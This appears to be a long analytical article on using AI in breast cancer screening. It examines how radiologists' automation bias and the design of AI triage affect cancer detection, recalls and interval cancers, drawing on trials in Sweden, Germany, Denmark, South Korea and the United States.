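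Replacing a reader with AI also changes arbitration. Arbitrations rose by 22% at the centre that arbitrated every proposed recall and by 142% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements. Most of the additional examinations were of healthy women, and an arbitrating pair that spends its session dismissing false AI flags may become quicker to dismiss later ones. Warren and colleagues didn't test this, but they could check whether pairs overruled the AI more often as the study went on.

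### Radiologists who see the AI while reading

Readers seem to dismiss AI's correct flags less often when it supports a radiologist directly. AI-STREAM studied this in single reading among 24,543 women in South Korea's national screening programme. Breast radiologists interpreted each mammogram alone, then read it again with AI before making the final decision (*The AI-STREAM Study*). With AI, they detected 13.8% more cancers and recalled 1,113 women instead of 1,100 (Diagnostic Imaging, 2025).

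If the radiologists found about five cancers per 1,000 women without AI, 13.8% more would be about 17 cancers, which exceeds the net increase of 13 recalls. In that case, they must have withdrawn some recalls of healthy women while adding recalls of women with cancer. Useful advice should have this effect, which is hard to reconcile with radiologists who either obey or ignore the AI.

But AI-STREAM provides little evidence about the kind of over-reliance that did most harm in the laboratory. The radiologists searched the images before they saw the AI's result, so a lack of marks couldn't have shortened that first search and could only have led them to dismiss a suspicion they already had. As in any sequential design, they may also have taken less care over the first reading, which would exaggerate the gain.

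In Eisemann and colleagues' German study, radiologists saw safety-net alerts on 2,233 examinations that they had judged unsuspicious. They accepted 1,077 of the alerts (48%), which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. They didn't defer much to the AI's "normal" tag either, sending 8,032 examinations with that tag to consensus. The resulting 1,905 recalls found 20 cancers. Recalls after an accepted alert found cancer 38% of the time, compared with 1% for recalls against the tag, a contrast much like the one in Stockholm.

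The German data also contain a possible sign of over-reliance. Among examinations that the AI classed as normal, radiologists found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 with AI support and 2.3 per 10,000 without it, although they sent about 5% to consensus either way. The "normal" label may have made them less attentive to the examinations that did show cancer. However, these rates are based on only 20 cancers in one group and 25 in the other, so the difference could be due to chance. The groups also weren't alike, because readers' habits led to more AI-normal examinations in the group with AI support.

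Matthew McCabe and colleagues published the largest study of AI support, conducted in the United States, in *Radiology* in July 2026. McCabe works for DeepHealth, which makes the software. According to the company's own account, *Study Shows AI Can Bring Specialist-Level Breast Cancer Detection to More Patients* (Axente, 2026), the study covers more than 577,000 examinations read by 95 radiologists at 109 sites. Radiologists saw the AI's marks and suspicion categories while they read. If they didn't recall a woman whose examination the AI had flagged as suspicious, a breast imaging expert reviewed the examination in a step called Safeguard Review.

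Hall (2026), in *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists*, reports that with AI, the detection rate among 60 general radiologists rose from 3.76 to 4.99 cancers per 1,000 examinations and their recall rate rose from 9.06% to 10.40%. That is roughly 11 extra recalls for each extra cancer detected, compared with about 24 recalls per cancer before AI. The 35 breast imaging specialists showed no significant change in detection or in the proportion of their recalls that found cancer.

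This looks like good use of AI by the readers who needed it most. *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading* reports a similar pattern from an earlier programme. With AI support, readers found 3.2 more cancers and made about seven more recalls per 1,000 examinations. In both cases, readers recalled more women when they used AI, unlike the radiologists in the Karolinska and Nottingham experiments, who had many more doubtful recalls to withdraw.

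The American study can't show how much of the gain came from changes in the general radiologists' own reading. Safeguard Review could have increased the number of cancers detected even if the radiologists had ignored the AI. The radiologists also knew about the review, and Hall notes that this may have affected how many women they recalled. Some may have recalled more women to avoid being corrected, while others may have relied on the expert to catch cancers they missed.

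The study compared two periods rather than randomly assigned groups. An earlier abstract of the work, *Multistage AI driven workflow improves general radiologist screening mammography performance*, gives the baseline as September 2021 to May 2022 and the AI period as August to December 2022. Any other change between the periods that affected the results would look like an effect of AI. McCabe and colleagues also had no data on interval cancers. If radiologists missed more of the cancers that the AI had failed to mark, the study would not have detected this as long as the extra cancers they found among those it had marked outnumbered the extra misses.

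Pesapane contrasts this result with the Nottingham experiment, published a week earlier, in which readers found far fewer cancers when the AI had missed them. He thinks the person reading beside the AI explains the difference. The choice of cases is a simpler explanation. The Nottingham researchers filled their set with AI errors, while the American radiologists saw the AI's ordinary output, most of which was right.

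### What happens when readers copy the AI

Following the AI can improve an individual reader's results but worsen those of the team. Researchers working with the screening programme in Victoria, Australia, showed this in a 2024 simulation based on 149,105 examinations. The simulation used the real decisions of the programme's readers to calculate what would have happened with the researchers' own AI in different roles.

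| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Average single reader | 66.3% | 95.6% |
| AI alone | 75.0% | 96.0% |
| Two human readers with arbitration | 79.8% | 96.0% |
| One human reader and AI, with human arbitration | 82.3% | 96.3% |

To simulate automation bias, the researchers took the human decisions that disagreed with the AI and switched a share of them to match it, whether the AI was right or wrong. Call that share k. For a single reader with AI support:

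sensitivity = 66.3% + k × (75.0% − 66.3%)

If the reader defers to the AI in half of all disagreements, sensitivity rises to about 71%. The bias helps because the AI is better than the average reader and, with only one reader, there is no second opinion to lose. With a suitable threshold, the AI could beat 74 of the programme's 81 busier readers on sensitivity, specificity or both, but the other seven might well do worse by deferring to it.

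The calculation goes the other way when AI replaces one of two readers. Suppose the arbitrator, the only person who sees the AI's result, always sides with it. When the first reader and the AI agree, their shared decision stands. When they disagree, the AI wins. Every final decision is then the AI's, and the programme pays two people to reproduce its result. Sensitivity falls from 82.3% to 75.0%, and for an arbitrator who gives way only some of the time:

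sensitivity = 82.3% − k × (82.3% − 75.0%)

It drops below the 79.8% of ordinary double reading once k exceeds about 34%. The arrangement can therefore tolerate a fair amount of automation bias, mainly because only the arbitrator is exposed to the AI.

If both readers see the AI's advice while they read, they can copy the same mistake, so a second reader offers less protection when the AI is wrong. In the Nottingham experiment, the median reader missed 29% of the cancers that the AI had missed when reading without AI, and 61% when reading with it. Suppose two such readers work separately, either can flag an examination, and their errors are otherwise unrelated. Both would miss 8% of these cancers without AI (0.29 × 0.29) and 37% with it (0.61 × 0.61). Each reader's miss rate about doubles, but the pair's more than quadruples. Real readers tend to miss the same faint cancers even without AI,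 so the true increase would be smaller.

The Australian simulation is probably too optimistic about arbitration. It assumes that the arbitrator recognises 97.5% of cancers, the rate the programme's real arbitrators achieved when two people had disagreed. Using AI changes which cancers go to arbitration. In London, the pairs dismissed about three-quarters of the later cancers that a reader or the AI had flagged. If arbitrators in Victoria did the same, much of the simulated gain from AI would be lost. The simulation varied how often people wrongly deferred to the AI, but in London the larger loss came from people wrongly overruling it.

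### Conditions for too much and too little reliance

How often the AI is right depends on what it has just told the reader, and on how common cancer is. Take an AI with the accuracy of ordinary double reading in the MASAI trial:

| Prevalence | Flagged examinations that are cancer | Unflagged examinations that are free of cancer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | 26% | 99.8% |
| 50% | 98% | 79% |

Radiologists in ordinary screening therefore learn from experience to distrust the AI's flags and to trust their absence. A reader who learned from the results of a set in which half the women have cancer would instead come to trust the flags and doubt their absence.

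Feedback in real programmes strengthens readers' distrust of AI flags. A panel that recalls a healthy woman because of an AI flag learns of the mistake within weeks, but if it dismisses a correct flag, it may not find out for two or three years, if ever. In Stockholm, only 19 of the 1,886 examinations that the AI alone had flagged led to a cancer diagnosis, so these flags must have looked wrong to the panel 99% of the time.

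The AI's place in the pathway also affects how much readers rely on it. They are most likely to rely on it too little when its flag arrives after two radiologists have already judged the examination normal, when the flag points to something faint, and when a panel has to agree to act on it. Extra marks and missing explanations probably add to the problem. If the panel does nothing, the flag is dismissed and the radiologists' original decision stands.

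Readers are most likely to rely too much on the AI when it finds nothing and they know this before finishing their own search. They can then agree with the AI by doing nothing. The risk of missing a cancer is greatest when a lone reader would have found it without the AI, or when two readers have both seen the same AI result. A lone reader who is less accurate than the AI may still do better on average by following it.

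One programme can easily have both problems. The same radiologist might miss one cancer because the AI marked nothing, and later vote against a correct AI flag in the consensus discussion. Both errors lower the number of recalls and cancers found, so the programme's overall figures would not show which had occurred.

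## Arranging AI triage when readers respond to it

Sorting examinations by AI score changes how common cancer is in each list that people read. Radiologists respond to that change and to any information they get from the AI about the list. A programme therefore has to consider their behaviour when it chooses the score thresholds, who reads each list, whether readers see the AI's category, and whether the lists are separate or mixed. It can also decide that nobody reads the lowest-risk examinations.

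In a low-risk list, cancer is rare and the AI has found little or nothing, and both make readers less likely to recall a woman. The AI has already underrated any cancers in this list, so readers tend to miss the same ones. In a high-risk list, cancer is common and the AI has found something suspicious, and both make readers more likely to recall. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues warn that high-risk lists will have this effect on radiologists. In their study, readers' specificity was only 67% at a cancer prevalence of 50%.

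### An example with two lists

Suppose that 700 of 100,000 women have cancer, and that the 10,000 examinations with the highest AI scores go on a high-risk list. If that list contains 595 of the cancers, its prevalence is 6.0%. The low-risk list has the other 90,000 examinations, with 105 cancers and a prevalence of 0.12%. The invented figures below compare readers who work the same way in both lists with readers who respond to the difference in prevalence.

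| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cancers found | Cancers missed | False recalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No response, high-risk list | 75% | 97% | 446 | 149 | 282 |
| No response, low-risk list | 75% | 97% | 79 | 26 | 2,697 |
| **No response, total** | | | **525** | **175** | **2,979** |
| Response, high-risk list | 82% | 93% | 488 | 107 | 658 |
| Response, low-risk list | 65% | 98.5% | 68 | 37 | 1,348 |
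| **Response, total** | | | **556** | **144** | **2,007** |

Overall, the programme finds more cancers with fewer false recalls when readers respond to the triage. In the high-risk list, they find 42 more cancers and make 376 more false recalls, or about nine for each extra cancer, which is worthwhile by any estimate. In the low-risk list, they miss about 11 more cancers and avoid 1,348 false recalls, or 128 for each extra cancer missed. If a missed cancer is 162 times as bad as a false recall, as in the American estimate, the response in the low-risk list does slightly more harm than good.

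The assumed shifts in threshold are about 1.5 times as large as the Boston and South Carolina experiments suggest. At the rate measured there (0.07 standard deviations for each doubling of the odds of cancer), readers would find about 557 cancers with about 2,200 false recalls, so the result doesn't depend much on the exact size of the shift. However, neither experiment tested a prevalence near 0.12%.

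Sensitivity in the low-risk list is much less certain, because AI reassurance could lower it more than the rarity of cancer alone would. The next table varies this sensitivity while keeping sensitivity in the high-risk list at 82%.

| Sensitivity in the low-risk list | Extra cancers missed there | Cancers found in both lists |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0 | 567 |
| 65% | 11 | 556 |
| 50% | 26 | 540 |
| 35% | 42 | 525 |
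| 20% | 58 | 509 |

A programme that checked only its total cancer detection would see no fall until readers were missing about two-thirds of the cancers in the low-risk list.

The margin is narrower if the AI sorts less well. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier studies in which the highest of ten score groups contained 87% to 90% of the cancers found at screening but only 45% of interval cancers. At the ratio of screen-detected to interval cancers in ordinary Swedish screening, that group would contain about 77% of all cancers. The low-risk list in the example would then contain 161 cancers instead of 105, and total detection would fall if sensitivity on that list dropped below 52%.

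### What simulations leave out

Researchers often estimate the effect of triage by applying AI scores to examinations that radiologists read years earlier. In a 2020 simulation, Karin Dembrower and colleagues used mammograms from 2009 to 2015, including those of 547 women with cancer. They calculated how many cancers found at screening would have been missed if radiologists had skipped the 60%, 70% or 80% of examinations with the lowest scores, according to AuntMinnie's *AI software can cut screening mammography workload*.

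*Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening in Capital Region* (Vejborg, 2026) describes the rules of a 2022 Danish simulation that used the readings of 114,421 women. The AI alone cleared examinations scoring below 5 out of 10, two radiologists read those in the middle, and women scoring above 9.989 went straight to recall. Sensitivity fell from 70.8% to 69.7% (about 12 more missed cancers), and false positives fell by a quarter (about 530 fewer false recalls).

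In both simulations, the researchers reused the radiologist's original decision for every examination that a person would still read. Fan, Thompson and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices*, call this the assumption of consistent behaviour. But the radiologists had made those decisions while reading ordinary worklists, without a label showing which women were at low risk. The simulations therefore assume that readers do not respond to triage, as in the "no response" half of the example above.

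Fan and colleagues argue that such a simulation gives a lower bound on the benefit, because readers of the remaining examinations will adjust their thresholds to the higher prevalence and do better. Their argument is reasonable if the readers adjust sensibly and nobody reads the low-risk list. The adjustment would probably be small, since leaving 70% of examinations unread raises prevalence from 0.7% to at most 2.3%. At the measured rate, the threshold would move by about 0.12 standard deviations. If someone still reads the low-risk list, the bound no longer holds, because that reader may miss cancers that the original readers found.

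Pooled results can also look more reassuring than they are. Sossavi and colleagues pooled studies of triage and found almost unchanged cancer detection (a ratio of 1.02) with 11% fewer recalls. Detection barely changed because each study had set its triage threshold to preserve the programme's earlier sensitivity.

### Where to cut the scores

Lång and colleagues published the number of cancers at each AI score among the first 40,000 women in the AI group of the MASAI trial, so one can calculate the effects of different score cutoffs. These counts include only cancers found at screening.

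| Scores in the high-risk list | Share of examinations | Share of detected cancers | Detected cancers per 1,000, high-risk list | Detected cancers per 1,000, low-risk list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7% | 85% | 72 | 1.0 |
| 9 and 10 | 15% | 95% | 38 | 0.4 |
| 8 to 10 | 23% | 98% | 26 | 0.2 |

Lowering the score threshold moves more cancers into the high-risk list, where readers are more alert, but makes cancer even rarer in the low-risk list. Radiologists found only six cancers among 30,464 women with AI scores of 1 to 7. A radiologist who read only these examinations, at 5,000 a year, would find about one cancer a year.

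If two people read the high-risk list, lowering the threshold to include score 9 would also more than double the number of second readings. One reader with AI support already found 23 cancers at that score, so the extra work is worthwhile only if that reader missed a fair number of others.

The low-risk list contains more cancers than the table suggests, because the table omits interval cancers. If 55% of MASAI's interval cancers scored 9 or less, as in the earlier studies, they would add about 0.9 cancers per 1,000 women to the 1.0 per 1,000 that readers found on that list. Readers would then have found only about half of the list's cancers. Many of the interval cancers are probably hard to see however triage is arranged.

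The same threshold can also produce different lists in different places. The manufacturer calibrated the AI in MASAI to put about a tenth of examinations at each score from 1 to 10, but 21% of the women scored 1 and only 7% scored 10. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when Google's AI ran at 12 sites in England, its scores had shifted so much that the threshold needed recalibrating. A programme should therefore set its threshold using recent scores from the women it screens and the machines it uses, as the MASAI researchers did for their extra-high-risk group.

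### The MASAI trial in Sweden

MASAI is the best test of triage so far because it randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. In the AI-supported group, a second radiologist read only the examinations with an AI score of 10 and could see the first radiologist's decision, as is usual in the trial's region. Radiologists saw the score in the worklist before opening an examination, and AI marks were available for scores of 8 to 10.

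Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) wanted readers to respond to the score, an effect they call a "beneficial bias" in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. They expected readers who knew the cancer prevalence to raise fewer false alarms among low-risk women and miss fewer cancers among high-risk women.

Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. They recalled 1,110 women with AI and 1,027 without it, but had only seven more false positives. The number of readings was 44% lower with AI.

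Over two years of follow-up, there were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*. Gommers and colleagues give rates of 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it did, because the plausible range runs from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase. With AI, fewer interval cancers were invasive (75 versus 89) or larger than 20 mm (38 versus 48).

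Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, but this increase overstates how many women avoided an interval cancer. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, while interval cancers fell by only 11. Without AI, most of the other 65 would probably have been found at a later screening or not at all.

The results by score look much like the invented example:

| AI score | Women | Recalled | Cancers found | Share of women without a detected cancer who were recalled |
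|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | 259 | 6 | 0.8% |
| 8 and 9 | 6,351 | 181 | 30 | 2.4% |
| 10 | 2,875 | 416 | 208 | 7.8% |

But the pattern doesn't prove that readers changed their thresholds. Healthy women reach the high-risk list because the AI flags something in their images, and a radiologist may find it suspicious too. A reader with a fixed threshold would also have recalled more of them. The high-risk examinations also had a second reader who could raise a false alarm. And about a quarter of the recalls at scores 1 to 9 were for symptoms the women had reported, which have little to do with how anyone read the images.

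The researchers didn't run the AI on the control group's mammograms, so the comparison that would settle this is missing. It should still be possible, because Lång and colleagues planned to store the trial's mammograms for tests of updated AI. If ordinary double readers recalled 6% of healthy women with a score of 10 and the MASAI readers recalled 7.8%, the additional recalls would come from the new arrangement.

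Lång and colleagues conclude from the unchanged false-positive rate that access to the AI didn't cause harmful automation bias. But that rate doesn't measure omission errors, and it would stay the same if more false alarms in one list offset fewer in the other. Somewhat better evidence is that 15% of the cancers radiologists found with AI had scores of 1 to 9, compared with 10% to 13% in the earlier studies. That share should have fallen if single readers had largely stopped looking for cancers in the low-risk list. But fewer women than planned had a score of 10, so we would expect somewhat more cancers below that score anyway.

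The radiologists did not defer to the AI. Their instructions were to recall women with scores in the top 1%, except for obvious false positives, but they recalled only 189 of the first 490. Of those 189, 136 had cancer.

Readers may have come to trust the AI more over time. The increase in detection with AI was 20% among the first 80,000 women and 29% in the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest the larger increase could reflect practice and the feedback readers received on recalled women. Subtracting the earlier counts from the final ones gives about 7.2 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 4.6 without it for the last 26,000 women. The difference between the two periods could be chance, but if trust did grow, readers' response to the AI in the low-risk list may have grown too.

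### Germany and Denmark

PRAIM, a German study by Eisemann and colleagues, kept two readers for every examination. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI software, which provided "normal" tags and safety-net alerts. After statistical adjustment for these choices, screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it. Recall rates were similar, at 3.7% with AI and 3.8% without it.

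The software had a tab that showed only the examinations tagged as normal, so that users could read them quickly one after another. Some radiologists read all of these as a separate low-risk list, then switched to other software for the rest. The median reading time was 16 seconds for tagged examinations and 30 seconds for those with neither a tag nor an alert. This difference doesn't show that the tag made anyone careless, because normal images are easier to read and the researchers couldn't time readings without AI for comparison.

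Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the AI's "normal" tag may prevent false recalls through automation bias, but their counts don't show this. Among women whose examinations the AI classed as normal, radiologists recalled 1.2% with AI support and 1.1% without it. The radiologists also found cancer less often in this group with AI support, so the tag may have made them less attentive rather than stricter about recalls, though there were too few cancers to be sure.

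Denmark's Capital Region introduced triage in November 2021. One radiologist reads the low-risk examinations, with the AI counting as the first reader, and two radiologists read the rest. According to Vejborg, who heads the programme, the AI score appears at the end of the examination.

By the end of 2022, the AI had placed 67% of 79,270 examinations in the low-risk group. Radiologists recalled 0.40% of the women in that group and 6.65% of the others. Of the 215 low-risk women recalled, 14 had cancer, and all 14 cancers were new or had changed since the previous mammogram. Unlike the AI, the radiologists could compare the images with earlier ones.

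In *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening*, Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues compared women screened before and after AI was introduced. Vejborg reports that the cancer detection rate rose from 0.70% to 0.82%, and that the recall rate, measured over a slightly longer period to the end of 2022, was 2.46%, compared with 3.09% before AI. But the recall rate had been 2.5% in the round before that, so 3.09% was unusually high and part of the fall may have been a return to normal.

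The women screened with AI had also generally waited longer since their previous screening, which gives cancers more time to grow. But waiting time can't explain the whole increase in detection, because detection also rose (from 0.64% to 0.96%) among women who had waited between 2.33 and 2.66 years.

A later analysis by Lauritzen and others covers 270,974 women and includes interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. Detection rose from 6.5 to 7.8 per 1,000 and sensitivity from 69.7% to 73.3%. The researchers highlight a fall in the interval cancer ratio from 30.3% to 26.7%, but this is the same result as the rise in sensitivity, because the two figures add up to 100%. Although screening found more cancers, the detection rates and ratios imply that interval cancers stayed at about 2.8 per 1,000 women.

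| | MASAI | PRAIM | Denmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Randomised groups | Radiologists chose when to use AI | Before and after |
| Readers of low-risk examinations | One | Two | One |
| Category visible before reading | Yes | Yes, as a "normal" tag | Score at the end of the examination |
| Cancers found per 1,000, without and with AI | 5.0 and 6.4 | 5.7 and 6.7 | 6.5 and 7.8 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000, without and with AI | 1.76 and 1.55 | No data | About 2.8 and 2.8 |
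| Change in number of readings | −44% | None | −36% |

### What programme totals can show

These results make it unlikely that triage does great harm overall. But they can't show how readers behave in each list, because every total combines the effects of the AI's sorting, the number of readers, the marks on the images and the readers' response to all three. The Danish researchers also want to separate the effects of sorting, AI support and earlier mammograms, according to AuntMinnie's *AI reduces breast radiologist workload, false-positive cases*. In RSNA News' *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload*, they say the results depend on the reading protocol and on how radiologists interact with the AI.

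Even a large trial can easily miss a drop in cancer detection in the low-risk list. In a group the size of MASAI's, the 11 additional missed cancers in the invented example would correspond to about six. The number of interval cancers in such a group varies by nine or ten from chance alone, and better reading in the high-risk list would offset the loss. Counting interval cancers separately for each list would be much more informative, especially with the same counts for women screened without AI.

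Cancer detection rates are weaker evidence than they look, because most come from studies without random assignment. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, reports a pooled increase in detection of 22% for such studies (range 8% to 37%). For randomised or paired studies, the increase is 13% (range from a 17% decrease to a 55% increase).

### Whether readers should see the category

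The argument for showing readers the category is that it is informative. A faint shadow is more likely to be cancer in a woman from the high-risk list, and a reader who ignores that will recall too few women from that list and too many from the low-risk list. Knowing the category also lets readers give more time to the examinations that need it. MASAI showed readers the category and had good results, which is a strong point in favour of doing so.

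The argument for hiding the category is that readers of the low-risk list are useful mainly for finding what the AI missed, and they are worse at this when they trust the AI. If an update or a new mammography machine makes the AI less accurate, readers who see the category may make the same errors.

The benefit of hiding the category depends on how it affects readers. If it only makes them stricter in the low-risk list, as in the invented example, hiding it would find about 11 more cancers but cause 1,348 more false recalls. That is worthwhile if a missed cancer is 162 times as bad as a false recall, but not at the ratio of 111 that Fan and colleagues estimate for European screening. If the category instead makes readers search less, they miss cancers without avoiding any false recalls, so hiding it would find 11 more cancers and add only reading time. The German counts are weak evidence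 of poorer searching, so it would be a mistake to assume that readers only become stricter.

A programme that wants to hide the AI's risk category from readers has to mix the high-risk and low-risk examinations and remove all the labels, and it can show the AI's marks only after the reader has made a decision. Hiding the labels achieves little if the lists stay separate, because readers soon notice that one of them contains hardly any cancers. Showing only the high-risk label doesn't work either, because readers can infer that an examination without one is low-risk.

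This can still save work. The first radiologist could read every examination in one mixed queue with a prevalence of 0.7%, and the software could then send only the high-scoring ones to a second radiologist. For 100,000 women this takes 110,000 readings, the same number as with separate lists. The second radiologist would know that cancer is common in the list, but being readier to recall is useful there. This seems the best arrangement where the low-risk list is a concern, though no trial has compared it with MASAI's arrangement. A programme could make that comparison by hiding the category in a random half of its reading sessions and comparing interval cancers by AI score. If readers do see the category, the programme should at least monitor each list separately.

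With separate lists, a screening programme must also decide who reads which. In the invented example, a radiologist who read 5,000 examinations a year would see about six cancers if they were all low-risk and almost 300 if they were all high-risk. Rotating readers between the lists keeps everyone familiar with cancers, although readers may still adjust to whichever list they are reading. In MASAI, only radiologists with more than two years' experience were allowed to read alone.

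Adding a second reader to the low-risk list would take many readings for each extra cancer found. If the two readers' errors were unrelated, the second would find 24 more cancers in 90,000 readings, and fewer if both tended to miss the same ones. Making sure that the single reader compares each examination with the previous one is probably better, since that is how the Danish radiologists could find cancers that the AI had missed.

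### Leaving the lowest-risk examinations unread

If nobody reads the low-risk list, readers can't respond to it, but every cancer in it goes undetected until symptoms appear or the next screening finds it. Sensitivity can only fall and specificity can only rise, so neither figure alone shows whether the change is a good one. Fan and colleagues, most of whom work at the FDA, recommend comparing expected utility instead. It combines cancers found and false recalls in one number:

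expected utility = cancers found − (false recalls / U)

U is how many times as bad a missed cancer is as a false recall. This is a simplified form of their measure and ranks the alternatives in the same way. They also give a version that needs only the detection rate and the recall rate:

detection rate − recall rate / (1 + U)

In a Norwegian simulation, double reading had a detection rate of 6.1 and a recall rate of 32 per 1,000 women. With U at 111, its utility is 6.1 − 32/112, or about 5.8. If nobody had read the 70% of examinations with the lowest scores, the rates would have been 5.3 and 12, and utility would have fallen to about 5.2. Utility also fell slightly when only 30% or 50% went unread.

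The table applies the same reasoning to an American simulation with a single reader, using the sensitivities and specificities that Fan and colleagues report. It assumes 10,000 women, 70 of whom have cancer.

| Share left unread | Extra cancers missed | False recalls avoided | Avoided for each cancer missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19% | 0.4 | 70 | 199 |
| 30% | 1.8 | 129 | 71 |
| 50% | 5.5 | 248 | 45 |
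| 70% | 10.3 | 377 | 37 |

With U at 162, only the smallest share gives a gain, and that gain is too small to distinguish from chance. With U between 18 and 35, as Dutch recall practice implies, every row would show a gain. The answer therefore depends heavily on U, which researchers have inferred from radiologists' habits.

The number of cancers in the low-risk group also depends on the AI. In the Norwegian simulation, leaving 70% of examinations unread would have missed 0.8 cancers per 1,000 women. In Denmark, a different AI placed 67% of examinations in the low-risk group, and radiologists found only 14 cancers there, or about 0.2 per 1,000 women screened. The next table shows what reading low-risk examinations achieved in the three programmes.

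| | Cancers found per 10,000 low-risk women | False recalls for each cancer found | Readings for each cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark, low-risk group | 2.6 | 14 | 3,800 |
| MASAI, scores 1 to 7 | 2.0 | 42 | 5,100 |
| PRAIM, tagged as normal | 1.3 | 94 | 15,500 |

With U at 111, the cancers found outweigh the false recalls in all three programmes, but expected utility leaves out the radiologists' time. At 30 seconds a reading and $200 an hour, each cancer found among low-risk women cost about $6,000 in Denmark, $8,500 in Sweden and $26,000 in Germany, where two people read each examination. Vejborg estimates that assessing one recalled woman takes as much work as 30 to 50 single readings, so the 215 Danish recalls added the equivalent of 6,000 to 11,000 readings to the 53,438 actual ones.

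Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal, cancer detection would have been 16.7% higher than without AI, instead of 17.6% higher, and recalls would have fallen by 15%. On these figures, reading those examinations looks almost unnecessary.

But the radiologists knew during those readings that the AI had called the examinations normal. If the tag made them less attentive, they found fewer cancers than they could have, and the readings look less useful than they should. At the rate in the group without AI support, radiologists would have found about 36 cancers among the tagged examinations instead of 20, with 45 false recalls for each cancer instead of 94. Before a programme decides to leave a list unread, it should therefore have radiologists who don't know the AI's category read a sample of it.

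## Safeguards and monitoring after AI is introduced

Interval cancers take two or three years to appear, so a screening service has to choose most of its safeguards before it knows whether readers rely on the AI too much. The table lists the main options in the order a service would need them. No trial seems to have isolated the effect of any one safeguard on interval cancers.

| Measure | Evidence |
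|---|---|
| Run the AI silently and set its threshold on recent local examinations | Good: real deployments have needed it |
| Record each reader's rates before launch | Statistical reasoning only |
| Have readers record a decision before they see the AI | Mixed: it protects the first search but not the final decision |
| Show the AI only as an alert after a negative reading | Fair: one large programme, without interval cancers |
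| Hide AI output that is probably wrong | Weak: one experiment outside mammography, with a side effect |
| Insert known cancers to keep readers alert | Weak: it mostly shifts the threshold |
| Insert known cancers to audit readers | Feasible, but untested as a safeguard |
| Retest the AI after every update or new machine | Good: both have changed recall rates |
| Train readers about automation bias | Weak |

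### Before launch

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* shows why local testing matters. The researchers set the threshold of a Google system on mammograms from around 2016, then ran it at two London services in the winter of 2023–24 without using its results in anyone's care. After about two weeks, the AI was flagging 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers were flagging 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers wanted the AI's rate to be within two percentage points of the first reader's, so they raised the threshold. The AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. Only the first service then met the target.

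Two weeks were enough because flags are common. About 2,200 examinations are enough to estimate a flag rate of 6% to within plus or minus one percentage point. But they include only about 15 cancers, too few to give more than a very rough estimate of sensitivity. To measure sensitivity, a service also needs stored mammograms with known outcomes, which are necessarily some years old and may come from machines it no longer uses.

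A silent period also protects the readers' first impression of the AI. Conti and colleagues describe research on "algorithm aversion", in which people who see an algorithm make mistakes early on later trust it less than its accuracy warrants. Readers who meet an AI that flags one woman in eight may learn to ignore it and continue to do so after the threshold is corrected.

The service should start recording each reader's recall and detection rates about a year before launch. Otherwise it can't tell whether the AI made a reader stricter or the reader was always strict.

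### When the AI appears

| Display | Extra reading time | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| At once | Usually little or none | Shortened searches, dismissed suspicions |
| After a recorded decision | About 14 hours a year per reader, at 10 seconds each | Correct suspicions that the reader withdraws |
| On request | Depends on how often readers ask | The same as "at once" if readers ask early |
| Only as an alert after a negative reading | A second look at a few examinations | False recalls, and cancers that reader and AI both miss |

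Showing the AI's output immediately is the most convenient option, and Conti and colleagues credit it with better sensitivity and specificity and shorter reading times. They say reading independently first raises sensitivity but can add false positives and time. Other evidence on reading time is mixed. Readers in Stockholm became faster with AI, RSNA reports no evidence of a difference in the experiment by Gommers and colleagues, and readers in the small chest X-ray experiment became slower. In the Nottingham experiment, where readers did much worse on cancers the AI had missed, the AI's marks were visible during reading.

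Having readers record a decision before they see the AI's output protects their initial search, provided that the software enforces this order. Instructions alone did not prevent the extra misses in the British CAD experiment. Readers can still abandon a correct suspicion once they see the output, and in Milan deciding first gave little protection against wrong advice.

A simple rule might close that gap, though nobody seems to have tested it. The AI could prompt a reader to add a recall, but the reader would need a second person's agreement to withdraw one after seeing the AI's output. A reader who examines 5,000 mammograms a year and flags 4% of them makes 200 flags. If AI led the reader to withdraw a fifth of those, as in Stockholm, the rule would require 40 second opinions a year, or less than an hour of a colleague's time.

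Showing the AI's output only on request may change little, because radiologists in the online experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues asked for it in 84% of tasks. In 2025, RSNA reported that Gommers's group was comparing immediate display with display on request.

The German safety net is the best example of an alert that appears only when the AI strongly disagrees with the reader. It led to one cancer diagnosis for every 11 alerts. The yield depends heavily on the threshold and on who has already read the images. In the GEMINI study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, an AI used as an additional check sent 1,345 examinations (12.4%) for extra arbitration. Readers recalled 55 of the women, and 11 had cancer, or one for every 122 extra readings. A stricter threshold would have sent 896 examinations and found 10 of the 11 cancers,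 so finding the eleventh took 449 more readings.

About 90% of the extra readings in GEMINI took no longer than a routine reading, which averages 59 seconds. The researchers conclude that this use of AI doesn't increase overall reading time, but by their figures it added 6% to the number of readings.

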